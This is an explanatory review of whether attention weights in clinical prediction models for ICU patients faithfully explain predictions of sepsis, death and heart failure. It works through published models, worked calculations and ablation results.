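# Attention weights as explanations in clinical time-series models: what survives ablation

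## What do attention weights do in a model of a patient's vital signs?

As a neural network processes an input, it computes an attention weight for each part, which sets how much that part counts in a weighted sum inside the network. In intensive care, researchers train such networks to predict sepsis (organ failure brought on by the body's response to an infection), death or sudden decline from the measurements in a patient's record. The network already computes the weights for every prediction, and *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) observes that developers have widely used them as a stand-in for an explanation. On this reasoning, if 40% of the weight fell on a blood test, the test is a large part of why the alarm went off. Whether that follows depends on how the network uses the weights in its calculations and on the unusual structure of hospital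 data.

### One patient, two kinds of measurement

On a patient's first day in intensive care, the bedside monitor might store her heart rate every five minutes, or 288 times in 24 hours. The laboratory might measure her lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, only at six in the morning and six in the evening. This is irregular sampling, where measurements come at uneven times and different variables are measured at different moments. Hospital databases usually keep fewer readings than the monitor takes, but they still hold more vital signs than laboratory results. In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) found that white patients in one Boston hospital's records had on average about 34 blood pressure readings in their first 24 hours and fewer than three tests of hematocrit, the share of red cells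 in the blood.

Most neural networks need a complete grid of numbers as input, usually with a row for each time step and a column for each variable. With hourly rows, twelve heart rates have to be reduced to one number. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), who ran a public contest in sepsis prediction, took the median in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*. In the lactate column, 22 of the 24 cells are empty and have to be filled with something. In *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021) put in zeros and added a second grid, the mask, with a 1 wherever someone had taken a measurement and a 0 wherever nobody had. This turned their 33 variables into 66 columns. Shorter time steps leave a larger share of the cells empty. With five-minute rows, the same two blood tests leave 286 of the 288 lactate cells empty, or 99% instead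 of 92%.

*Set Functions for Time Series* (Horn, Moor and colleagues, 2020) instead drops the grid and treats a record as an unordered set of triples, each with a time, a variable and a value, such as (06:00, lactate, 2.1). Our patient's day becomes 290 triples with no empty cells and no invented values. Each triple includes a time, so the order of events can still be recovered.

A missing value can also be evidence about the patient, which is called informative missingness. Doctors order a lactate test when they are worried, so the order itself is a clue to the patient's condition before anyone reads the result. *MILM* (2026) extends the idea to timing, since increasingly frequent laboratory tests may be a sign that a patient is getting worse. Shi and colleagues trained a model to predict death in the next 12 hours using only how often staff had measured each variable and how many hours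 had passed without a reading. It ranked patients with a score of 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for a model given the actual values.

Illness is only one reason for these patterns. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that among 10,000 patients who had anesthesia, those in the sickest class they compared had five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest. But Mehdizavareh, Santangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series*, list clinicians' concern and local habits alongside the patient's state, and *Moving beyond the empty cell* (2026) cites an analysis in which staff checked the blood sugar of Hispanic patients 11% more often than that of equally ill white patients. Singh and colleagues got mixed results when they gave models the mask.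 It raised accuracy by 1.2% to 7.7% when the model assessed a whole stay after the fact. When the model predicted sepsis hour by hour, as it would on a ward, the version without the mask did slightly better, because the mask led to more false alarms as well as earlier detections.

A high attention weight on the six o'clock lactate is an ambiguous explanation of a model's prediction. It may reflect the value, 2.1, or the doctor's decision to order the test. A screen that highlights "lactate 2.1" suggests that the value mattered. If the decision to test mattered instead, the highlight reflects a suspicion the doctor already had.

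### The softmax and the weighted sum

The weights themselves come from a short calculation. For each item j in the input, the network computes a score eⱼ. Commonly it does this by comparing two lists of numbers, a "query" that stands for what the sum is for and a "key" that describes the item: it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. Training adjusts the numbers behind both. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into weights that are all positive and add up to one:

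aⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

The network also computes a value vⱼ for each item, and the output of the attention layer is the weighted sum:

r = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

In a real network, each value is a list of dozens of numbers. The whole calculation fits in a small table if we use one number per value and made-up scores for three measurements.

| Measurement | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
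|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| Heart rate | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 1.6 | 0.392 |
| Temperature | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −1.0 | −0.090 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | 0.435 |

The layer passes on 0.435. If all three scores had been equal, each weight would have been one third and the layer would have passed on the plain average, 0.267. Horn and colleagues start training with equal weights on all measurements and let the network learn different ones.

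Lactate has nearly two thirds of the weight in this example, but heart rate contributes almost three times as much to the sum. The network computes weights and values separately, so a large weight can multiply a value close to zero. The temperature reading lowers the sum, which no weight could show because softmax weights are never negative. The sum, 0.435, is also only an intermediate result, and later layers may amplify it, reverse its sign or barely use it.

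Because the weights must add up to one, each also depends on how many other items there are. If both lactate tests in the full-day example score 2 and all 288 heart rates score 0, each lactate test gets a weight of 0.024 and each heart rate 0.003. A list of the top measurements would put the two lactates first, but the heart rates together hold 95% of the weight. "Lactate mattered most" and "heart rate mattered most" are both fair readings of these weights, and they differ because heart rate was sampled far more often than lactate.

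The items being weighted also matter. Some models weight time steps, so the clinician learns that 2 p.m. counted heavily but not which of the 2 p.m. measurements did. Weights over variables can single out lactate but not a particular lactate test. Horn and colleagues weight single measurements, which is the most specific option. *GARLIC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model for intensive care, combines levels. It computes weights over the variables within each hour and then over the hours, and multiplies the two as a step towards a score for each variable in each hour.

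Other layers have usually processed the items before they reach the attention layer, and Jin and colleagues give this as a reason for caution. A recurrent network, for instance, reads the record hour by hour and carries a running summary forward, so the attention weight for 2 p.m. applies to a summary that includes the whole morning. A high weight on 2 p.m. may therefore reflect something that happened at 9 a.m.

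### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Jin and colleagues define an attribution method as one that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a chosen output. The simplest such method, here called raw attention, uses attention weights directly as importance scores.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. The paper is about language models, but its terms are now used well beyond them. An explanation can have either quality without the other. If a model relies on the hour at which a nurse took a blood sample, a faithful explanation would highlight the hour, and a doctor would find it absurd. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation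 as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics could be misled in much the same way.

Expert approval cannot establish that an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Wang and colleagues show a patient who developed sepsis and whose importance scores peaked after hour 12, just as blood pressure and bicarbonate fell and heart rate and creatinine (a marker of kidney trouble) rose. Any intensive-care doctor would find these scores plausible. But that judgment rests on what doctors know about sepsis, and a model that reached its answer some other way could have produced scores that looked just as plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough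 to judge the explanation, they would not need one.

Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable", a label often applied to attention, is a claim that needs testing like any other. Because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of looking for a single counterexample to disprove it.

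### The data and the tests

Most experiments on clinical attention use a handful of public datasets. MIMIC-III holds records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, covers 65,366 intensive-care patients at the same hospital (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024). Two others come from yearly contests run through PhysioNet, an online archive of medical data. The 2012 contest drew its stays, each at least 48 hours long, from an earlier MIMIC release, according to *Accessing the public MIMIC-II intensive care relational database for clinical research*. Reyna and colleagues organized the 2019 contest, which used data from three hospital systems. The last two columns of the table give figures after preprocessing by Wang and colleagues, who did not use MIMIC-IV.

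| Dataset | Size | Usual prediction | Patients or stays with the outcome | Empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | over 40,000 patients, 2001–2012 | death in hospital | 11.6% | 98.1% |
| MIMIC-IV | 94,458 stays, 2008–2022 | varies | varies | varies |
| PhysioNet 2012 | 12,000 stays | death in hospital | 14.2% | 94.8% |
| PhysioNet 2019 | 40,336 public and 24,819 hidden patients | sepsis | 7.3% | 85.8% |

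The share of empty cells depends on the grid as well as on the patients. Keski-Valkama (2026), in *Measurement-Triggered Channel Memories for Irregularly Sampled Clinical and Wearable Time Series*, counts about 85% of cells empty for 2012 and 80% for 2019 in another widely used version of the data from the same two contests. The four datasets are also not fully independent, because Beth Israel Deaconess supplied all of the first three and part of the fourth. A finding that holds on all four may still partly reflect how one hospital orders its tests.

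Two measures of accuracy recur. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Shi and colleagues' models had AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.85. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes what share of alarms are correct as the threshold drops to catch more true cases. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of patients with the outcome, so AUPRC is more informative than AUROC when the outcome is rare. The model with an AUROC of 0.85 had an AUPRC of 0.18, compared with 0.019 for guessing, so it did much better than chance, but most of its alarms were still false at many thresholds. Neither measure gives more credit for earlier warnings. At the hospital whose data the 2019 contestants had never seen, Reyna and colleagues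 found almost no correlation between AUROC and a score they had designed to reflect clinical usefulness.

In a component ablation, researchers remove part of a model, such as the attention layer, usually retrain what is left, and check whether accuracy falls. The choice of accuracy measure can change how important the part looks. When Keski-Valkama switched off two components of a sepsis model that keep track of time and retrained it, AUROC fell by 1.6 points but AUPRC fell by 6.7 (both on a scale of 100). In a weight intervention, researchers keep the trained model, overwrite its attention weights with other numbers, and check whether the prediction for a given patient changes. In an input-removal test, they leave the weights alone, remove the measurements that an explanation ranks high or low, and check whether the prediction or the accuracy changes as the ranking implies it should.

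## How do clinical models turn weights into explanations?

The simplest way to turn attention weights into an explanation is to plot them. Two papers did this for intensive care in February 2019, and researchers still show clinicians similar heatmaps. Other designs also calculate a contribution score, which combines each weight with whatever it multiplies to show how much an input adds to or subtracts from the predicted risk.

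### Heatmaps of hours and days

*DeepSOFA* (Shickel, Loftus and colleagues, 2019) predicts every hour whether a patient will die in hospital. Its inputs are blood oxygen saturation and the 13 variables used to calculate SOFA, a bedside score of organ failure. At each new hour, an attention layer on top of a recurrent network divides the weight among all the hours so far. The paper shows these weights as a heatmap, in which each column is a moment of prediction and the darkest squares mark the hours with the most weight. The model predicted death better than SOFA did, with a mean AUROC of 0.90 on patients from a hospital not used in training, against 0.79 and 0.85 for two ways of using SOFA scores.

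Shickel and colleagues wrote that the weights let them see "exactly which hours" were most important to the model, and that the model could "justify its mortality predictions by changes in each of the input variables". The second claim goes beyond the weights, which are assigned to hours, not variables. In their example of a survivor, the weight moved to the fifth hour and stayed there for the remaining seven hours. The team then looked up the patient's measurements, found a fall in creatinine and rises in urine output and consciousness, and concluded that these had contributed to the prediction of survival. They may be right, but the heatmap could have looked the same if the network had used the blood pressure at hour five.

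Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, wanted weights that belonged to variables. They predicted sepsis, heart attacks and the use of the antibiotic vancomycin, day by day over as much as two weeks, from up to 225 variables. They put the attention layer at the front of the network, before anything had mixed the inputs. If xₖ is the list of 14 daily values of variable k, the layer computes

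aₖ = softmax(Wₖxₖ) and yₖ = aₖ ⊙ xₖ

where training sets the numbers in Wₖ, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A recurrent network then reads the reweighted values yₖ.

Each weight belongs to one variable on one day. The softmax runs over the days of a single variable, so every variable's weights add up to one over the stay, and a useless variable gets as much total weight as the best predictor. A weight of 0.5 on Tuesday's platelet count means that Tuesday stood out from the other days for platelets, not that platelets mattered more than lactate. Kaji and colleagues list the top variable for each day, which encourages that comparison. They also rescaled each variable so that its average was zero, so an average reading remains zero whatever its weight.

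These weights, like all softmax weights, have no sign, so they cannot show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk. Kaji and colleagues acknowledge this. Their sepsis model put a lot of weight on the day's highest diastolic pressure (the lower of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading). They suggest that a fall in this pressure might signal the start of septic shock, and that a rise might signal the fluids that doctors use to treat it. The weight is consistent with both explanations, so it does not show which is right.

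Their heatmaps were more useful for finding a flaw in the models. The models gave heavy weight to nitroglycerin, a heart drug, on the day of one patient's heart attack, and to a different antibiotic shortly before another patient needed vancomycin. Kaji and colleagues concluded that their models had learned to predict events from doctors' reactions to them, and that such a tool would repeat clinicians' own assessments to them. The six o'clock lactate is ambiguous in the same way. Developers may be able to use a rough heatmap to decide which inputs to investigate, even if it is too rough to explain an alarm to a doctor.

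*Early Prediction and Prognosis in Acute Kidney Injury Using a Biomarker-Aware Transformer* (2026) uses one patient with 475 recorded events as an example. For each of three blood tests, it plots the ten events with the strongest links to that test and presents them as the events "the model relied on most".

### What a weight on a hidden state belongs to

DeepSOFA applies its weights to a recurrent network's running summaries, called hidden states, so a weight on hour five also covers the hours before it. Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, point out that these summaries also blend the variables, so attention over them is a biased measure of which variable mattered. Their network gives each variable a separate block of the hidden state. It computes weights over the time steps within each variable and then over the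 variables. In one version, the blocks run entirely in parallel. In another, the gates that control how much of each block to keep depend on all the variables, so other variables can still influence a block. In both versions, a weight on the 2 p.m. heart rate covers the heart rate's history up to 2 p.m.

Many newer clinical models use a transformer, a network built from layers of self-attention. Each layer rewrites the representation of every item using a weighted sum over all the items. After one layer, the representation of the six o'clock lactate already contains some information from the heart rates. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in the language model BERT and found it strong. A word's own share of its representation shrank from layer to layer, although it usually remained the largest. A weight in a late layer is therefore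 some evidence about the item in that position, but it also partly reflects other items. The measurements were on short English texts, so it is uncertain how far they apply to hospital records.

Horn and colleagues avoid mixing of this kind. In their model, a small network h turns each measurement sⱼ into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model, without using any other measurement. Several attention heads, each with its own set of weights, then average the embeddings. Each head's query is the same for every patient, while the key for a measurement depends on that measurement and on a summary of the whole record. The output of head i, with weight aᵢⱼ on measurement j, is

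rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ h(sⱼ)

Each weight belongs to one measurement, but Horn and colleagues overstate what this makes possible when they write that it allows them to quantify how much an individual observation contributed to the output. The model joins the outputs of the heads and passes them through another neural network before it makes a prediction, and that network can combine its inputs so that there is no unique way to divide the result among them. Suppose one unit passes on only the amount by which its input exceeds 1. Two measurements that supply 0.6 each will produce 0.2 together and nothing separately, and the weights don't determine how to divide the 0.2 between them.

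Horn and colleagues illustrate one head's weights on three blood pressure variables in one patient. For arterial line pressure, which the monitor records continuously, the weights were highest after a sudden rise. For cuff readings, which staff take now and then, the weights were also high where the readings were close together. Horn and colleagues interpret this as reflecting the clinicians' concern, which would make it a case of informative missingness. However, the prediction depends on all the heads, and each has its own weights.

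### RETAIN's contribution score

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, had already found a way to keep the inputs separate all the way to the prediction. Their model uses recurrent networks only to compute the weights. The inputs themselves pass through nothing but multiplication and addition until a final step turns the total into a probability. The team used it to predict heart failure in primary care patients from the diagnoses, drugs and procedures in the previous 18 months of their records. For one patient, the calculation has five steps:

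1. Each visit j is a list xⱼ with a 1 for every medical code in that visit's record and a 0 for every other code. Each code k has its own list of numbers, Eₖ, and the model adds up the lists for the codes that are present to get the visit's embedding: vⱼ = Σₖ xⱼₖEₖ.
2. A recurrent network reads the visits from the latest to the earliest, and a softmax turns its outputs into one weight αⱼ for each visit.
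3. A second recurrent network produces a list βⱼ for each visit, with a number between −1 and 1 for every entry of vⱼ.
4. The model combines the visits into one list: c = Σⱼ αⱼ(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ).
5. It multiplies the entries of c by a list of output coefficients w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The result is the log-odds of heart failure, the logarithm of the odds, which a fixed function converts into a probability. Log-odds of zero correspond to 50%.

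If we put the sum from step 1 into steps 4 and 5, the prediction becomes a sum with one term for each code at each visit:

log-odds = b + Σⱼ Σₖ αⱼ [w · (βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ)] xⱼₖ

The dot means that we multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Each term is the contribution score of one input:

ωⱼₖ = αⱼ [w · (βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ)] xⱼₖ

Choi and colleagues note that α alone identifies an influential visit but not why it was influential. They call β "variable-level" attention, but it weights entries of the embedding, and each entry combines many codes. Only the whole product is specific to one code, and unlike α, it can be negative. If the input were a laboratory result instead of a code, xⱼₖ would be the result itself, and the score would grow with it if the weights stayed the same.

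RETAIN's recurrent networks blend the visits when they compute α and β, but the model applies those weights to embeddings that each contain a single visit. Its design therefore does not fit the criticism by Guo and colleagues, who list it among the models whose attention suffers from blended hidden states.

RETAIN's design did not visibly reduce accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.871, the same as an ordinary recurrent network's, while logistic regression reached 0.790. Choi and colleagues then looked at one patient who developed heart failure. Old codes for skin problems contributed little to the prediction, and recent codes for heart disease contributed a lot. When the team added two heart drugs to the record, the drugs had negative scores.

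### Scores for single measurements

*Self-Supervised Transformer for Sparse and Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Clinical Time-Series* (Tipirneni and Reddy, 2022) applies the idea to irregular intensive-care data. Its model, STraTS, treats a record as a set of triples, as Horn and colleagues do, and gives each triple an embedding zᵢ. A transformer turns these into new embeddings cᵢ that also contain information about the rest of the record. The model computes a weight aᵢ from each cᵢ and predicts death in hospital from the weighted sum Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ and the patient's age and sex. Because each cᵢ combines information from several measurements, its weight can't be attributed to just one.

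The interpretable variant, I-STraTS, computes the weights from cᵢ in the same way but applies them to the original embeddings zᵢ. It also feeds age and sex directly into the last step, so that

log-odds = b + (terms for age and sex) + Σᵢ aᵢ(w · zᵢ)

The score of observation i is then its attention weight times the output coefficients applied to its embedding:

sᵢ = aᵢ(w · zᵢ)

A measurement's score can differ greatly from its attention weight. Suppose a record has two measurements with attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the terms w · zᵢ are +0.5 and −2.0. The first measurement contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.3 and the second 0.4 × (−2.0) = −0.8. A heatmap of the weights would rank the first measurement higher, although the second has more than twice the effect on the total, in the opposite direction. If the other terms are zero, the log-odds are −0.5 and the predicted risk is 38%.

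Tipirneni and Reddy report that the variant is slightly less accurate than the full model. The table also shows the best of the six other models they tested, which was a recurrent network on both datasets.

| Dataset | Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | STraTS | 0.891 | 0.577 |
| | I-STraTS | 0.887 | 0.556 |
| | Best other model | 0.886 | 0.559 |
| PhysioNet 2012 | STraTS | 0.839 | 0.498 |
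| | I-STraTS | 0.833 | 0.478 |
| | Best other model | 0.833 | 0.481 |

The loss of about two points of AUPRC is small in absolute terms, but it equals STraTS's entire lead over the best competitor. Tipirneni and Reddy argue that pretraining, in which the model first learns to forecast a patient's next measurements, can make up for the loss. On both datasets, I-STraTS with pretraining had a higher AUPRC than STraTS without it. But pretraining helps both versions, so the fair comparison is the one in the table.

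The I-STraTS paper illustrates its scores with an 85-year-old woman who died on her sixth day in intensive care. From the 380 measurements of her first day, I-STraTS predicted a 94% risk of death (log-odds of about 2.75). Age had the highest score, 0.458, followed by lactate at 0.175 and LDH (an enzyme that leaks from damaged tissue) at 0.115. The scores for lactate and LDH are averages over the day's readings, which affects the ranking. A vital sign with 24 readings and an average score of 0.03 would add 0.72 to the log-odds, more than her age did, and still miss the paper's list of the top five.

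A score can change even when the measurement does not. The same patient's verbal response, part of a standard coma scale, stayed at the lowest possible value all day while its score rose. The increase must have come from the time of the reading or from the attention weight. I-STraTS could help separate such effects because zᵢ is the sum of variable, value and time embeddings, so each score splits into three parts. A large part for "lactate" and a small one for "2.1" would suggest that the model responded mainly to the fact that the test was done. Tipirneni and Reddy report only the totals. The split would also need careful interpretation, because the model could store the same constant in either the variable's or the value's embedding without changing its predictions.

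### What the sum leaves out

In RETAIN and I-STraTS, the contribution scores and the constant add up exactly to the log-odds of the prediction. They do not add up to the probability, because a score of +0.3 moves a risk of 50% by more percentage points than a risk of 94%. And the sum is exact only for the weights that the model computed for this patient. Choi and colleagues state that they hold α and β fixed when they interpret a prediction, but in the working model both depend on the input. If we write tᵢ for w · zᵢ and L for the weighted sum Σᵢ aᵢtᵢ, a small change in an input x has two effects:

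dL/dx = Σᵢ aᵢ(dtᵢ/dx) + Σᵢ tᵢ(daᵢ/dx)

With the weights fixed, only the first sum remains. The second sum is the effect of the input on the weights, including the weights of other measurements.

This matters even in the example with two measurements. Dropping the second measurement would raise the log-odds from −0.5 to +0.5, because the weights must add up to one and the first measurement would take all the weight. The second measurement's score of −0.8 suggests a rise only to +0.3. Dropping the first measurement instead would lower the log-odds to −2.0. That change of 1.5 is larger than the change of 1.0 from dropping the second, even though the first measurement's score is only +0.3.

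If the attention scores of the remaining measurements stay the same, dropping measurement i lowers the log-odds L by aᵢ(tᵢ − L)/(1 − aᵢ). In a record with hundreds of measurements, each weight is usually small and the denominator is close to one, but the effect still depends on how tᵢ compares with the weighted average L. A measurement with a positive contribution can even hold the risk down. For example, if two measurements have equal weights and terms of +3 and +1, the second contributes +0.5, but removing it raises the log-odds from 2 to 3. I-STraTS computes its weights from the whole record, so removing a measurement would also shift the balance among the remaining weights.

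An experiment by Choi and colleagues shows how large the missing part can be. When they fed the heart failure patient's visits to RETAIN in reverse order, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%. Reversing the visits does not change their embeddings, and the sum in step 4 does not depend on the order of its terms, so the entire fall came through α and β. The contribution scores for either order add up correctly, but they include no term for the order of events, which was the only thing the experiment changed.

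The experiment with the two heart drugs has a similar complication. The drugs had negative scores of their own, but they also reduced the positive scores of heart valve disease and an irregular heartbeat at the last visit. The disease codes had not changed, so this part of the drugs' effect came through the weights and appears in the diseases' scores.

### Chains of influence

A list of contribution scores treats each measurement as a separate item. Li and Padman (2025), in *Chain-of-Influence*, set out to show how one variable affects another on the way to a prediction. They give the example of declining kidney function that leads to a change of medication, which then affects later test results and hospital stays. Their model borrows RETAIN's two kinds of weights and places a stack of transformer layers between the weighted inputs and the prediction. For variable i at time t, they define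 a local contribution

C(t, i) = αₜ Σₖ βₜₖEₖᵢxₜᵢ

where k runs over the entries of the embedding. They then average the transformer's attention between each pair of times, over all its layers and heads, to get A(t, t′). The influence of variable i at time t on variable j at a later time t′ is the product

I(t, i; t′, j) = C(t, i) × A(t, t′) × C(t′, j)

The largest products appear as arrows in a diagram that runs from early measurements to the prediction. Li and Padman call the diagram a "granular audit trail".

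The formula for C resembles RETAIN's score but lacks the output coefficients w. The embedding passes through the transformer layers and another small network before the prediction, so there is no fixed set of coefficients. The values of C therefore do not add up to the prediction, and their signs do not show whether a variable raised or lowered the risk. Even so, one of the paper's diagrams uses red arrows for influences that increase risk and blue arrows for protective ones. The average A also has problems. Brunner and colleagues caution against adding up attention to one position across layers, because the position may hold a different mixture of inputs in each layer. A combines 16 sets of weights from eight layers in the version of the model that worked best on Li and Padman's kidney data.

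A more basic difficulty is that A links times and contains no information about pairs of variables. Its value between visit 5 and visit 6 is the same whether the arrow runs from hemoglobin to bicarbonate or from diabetes to hospital costs. The strongest arrow between two visits will always join the variable with the largest C at the first to the variable with the largest C at the second, even if the two are unrelated. The arrows only combine each visit's separate ranking of variables with the link between the visits, though they look like findings about how variables interact.

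Li and Padman test part of their explanation by masking inputs in MIMIC-IV and in the records of 1,422 kidney patients with eight visits each. In the kidney data, masking the visit with the highest temporal weight changed the log-odds by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.08 for a visit with a low weight. In MIMIC-IV, where the "visits" are hours, the changes were 0.38 and 0.09. Masking the top-ranked variable throughout the kidney record changed the log-odds by 0.51, compared with 0.11 for a low-ranked one. This is good evidence that the rankings of times and variables track what the model is sensitive to. It does not test the arrows, because they did not alter a variable at one visit and check whether its supposed influence on a particular variable at the next visit changed.

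The paper's limitations section describes the chains as statistical associations, not causal pathways. Its discussion of an individual patient is less careful, describing a diagnosis of stage 5 kidney disease at one visit as leading to the next two visits in a "self-reinforcing" chain in which each occurrence "amplifies" the later burden of disease. Stage 5 disease is effectively irreversible, as Li and Padman themselves note, so the diagnosis would stay in the record from visit to visit even if the model had learned nothing about how one visit affects another.

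## What happens to accuracy when the weights are removed?

Heatmaps and contribution scores both depend on the attention weights affecting the prediction. The simplest check is a component ablation, in which researchers retrain the model without the weights. Rosnati and Fortuin (2019) did this in *MGP-AttTCN* with a model that predicts sepsis up to six hours before it begins. Removing one of the model's two sets of weights left accuracy about the same on labels the researchers had made themselves. They still considered those weights useful for interpreting the predictions.

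### From scattered measurements to two sets of weights

The model uses 24 variables that change over time (seven vital signs and 17 laboratory tests), plus age, sex and the unit that first admitted the patient. To fill the gaps between measurements, it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits curves through scattered points and keeps track of how uncertain they are. The method assumes that two readings resemble each other less the further apart they are in time, with a correlation of

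exp(−|t − t′| / λ)

Training produced two values for λ, about two hours and about 64 hours. A reading from four hours ago has a correlation of 0.14 with the present on the two-hour scale and 0.94 on the 64-hour scale. The model relies more on the short scale for vital signs and on the long one for laboratory tests, so it treats a four-hour-old lactate as a much better guide to the present than a four-hour-old heart rate. It also learns which variables rise and fall together, so it can estimate the result of a test nobody ordered from the measurements staff did take.

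The model draws several possible curves for each variable and evaluates them every hour, giving a complete 25-hour grid. If the record is shorter, rows of zeros fill the start.

Two temporal convolutional networks then take the grid as input. Each slides a short list of learned multipliers along the series, using only the current hour and earlier ones. A softmax converts one network's output into α, a single weight for each hour. A sigmoid converts the other network's output into β, a weight between 0 and 1 for each cell of the grid, which holds one variable at one hour.

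The model computes one α and one β for the outcome "sepsis" and another pair for "no sepsis". If yⱼₖ is the value of variable k at hour j, rescaled so that its average is zero, the score for outcome d is

S(d) = Σⱼ Σₖ αⱼ(d) βⱼₖ(d) yⱼₖ

The log-odds of sepsis are the score for sepsis minus the score for no sepsis. The design resembles RETAIN, except that each β here multiplies the value of one variable instead of an entry of an embedding.

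Rosnati and Fortuin illustrate the weights with a figure for one patient, whose high heart rate raised the predicted risk while a low prothrombin time (a measure of how fast blood clots) reduced it. They describe these effects as positive and negative attention weights. Neither α nor β can be negative, so the figure must show the weights after some further step, such as multiplying them by the values. A clinician found the figure plausible. However, the low prothrombin values were unmeasured. The Gaussian process had inferred them from other measurements, so the effect attributed to prothrombin really came from whichever measurements the inference used.

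### Two ways of labeling sepsis

Rosnati and Fortuin ran their experiments on MIMIC-III with two sets of labels. Both follow the 2016 definition of sepsis, which requires a suspected infection and a rise of two points in the SOFA score. A suspected infection appears in the records as antibiotics and a blood culture close together in time. SOFA adds up points for six organ systems, and the two sets of labels differ in how they handle a missing score for one of them.

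One set of labels came from Moor and colleagues, who built the earlier sepsis model MGP-TCN. They did not calculate a total score if any component was missing. Rosnati and Fortuin instead assumed that an untested organ was healthy, which a clinician told them is standard practice. They identified 7,936 patients with sepsis, compared with 1,797 under the older rule. The older rule also tends to date sepsis later. For example, if a patient's liver fails while staff are measuring little else, and a general collapse follows, the new rule dates the onset to the liver failure and the older rule dates it to the collapse.

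Rosnati and Fortuin argue that the older labels make the task easier, because patients with complete measurements are probably sicker and already closely monitored. Every model they tried on both sets of labels had a higher AUROC on the older labels.

They cut each healthy patient's record to the length of a septic patient's so that a model could not recognize healthy patients by their longer stays. They then made copies of each record that stopped between zero and six hours before onset. Sepsis began a median of 3.4 hours after admission, so many patients had no usable data six hours before onset. With the new labels, the dataset shrinks from 20,075 patients at onset to 4,876 at six hours before. Results at these two times may therefore differ because the patients are different, as well as because predicting further ahead is harder.

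### What each removal did

The table shows AUROC on a scale of 100. In the last column, a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, replaces the entire attention network and works from the same Gaussian process. Rosnati and Fortuin do not define the ± figures, but they roughly indicate how much the results varied.

| Labels | Hours before onset | Full model | Without α | Without β | Logistic regression |
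|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 6 | 65.7 ± 1.6 | 66.7 ± 1.1 | 56.6 ± 1.1 | 65.2 ± 1.2 |
| New | 3 | 65.7 ± 1.2 | 65.4 ± 0.8 | 57.0 ± 1.2 | 65.1 ± 0.8 |
| New | 0 | 65.9 ± 0.6 | 67.7 ± 0.7 | 62.1 ± 0.8 | 67.5 ± 0.4 |
| Moor | 6 | 76.7 ± 1.4 | 67.3 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 3.1 | 72.7 ± 1.4 |
| Moor | 3 | 76.3 ± 0.9 | 69.9 ± 1.4 | 72.6 ± 1.6 | 76.8 ± 1.2 |
| Moor | 0 | 82.3 ± 0.7 | 76.9 ± 0.7 | 79.3 ± 1.0 | 83.5 ± 0.4 |

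On the new labels, removing α changed AUROC by no more than 0.3 points between two and five hours before onset. Rosnati and Fortuin conclude that α neither helped nor hurt significantly, which slightly understates how much α hurt accuracy close to onset. At onset, the model without α was better by 1.8 points of AUROC and 3.5 points of AUPRC, which is more than the ± figures. Its AUPRC was higher at all seven time points, though often by less than a point.

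On Moor's labels, the same removal lowered AUROC at every time point, by 4.7 to 9.4 points. When the loss looks worst depends on the measure. Six hours before onset, AUROC fell by 9.4 points but AUPRC by only 0.8, which is within the ± figures. At onset, AUROC fell by 5.4 points and AUPRC by 9.3.

Removing β lowered AUROC on both sets of labels, by 3.8 to 11.9 points on the new ones and 2.3 to 7.0 on Moor's. So β mattered more than α on the new labels, while α mattered more on Moor's at every time point. Rosnati and Fortuin also tried a Gaussian process that assumes smoother curves, which lowered AUROC by as much as 3.1 points on the new labels. On those labels, the method of filling gaps apparently mattered more than α did.

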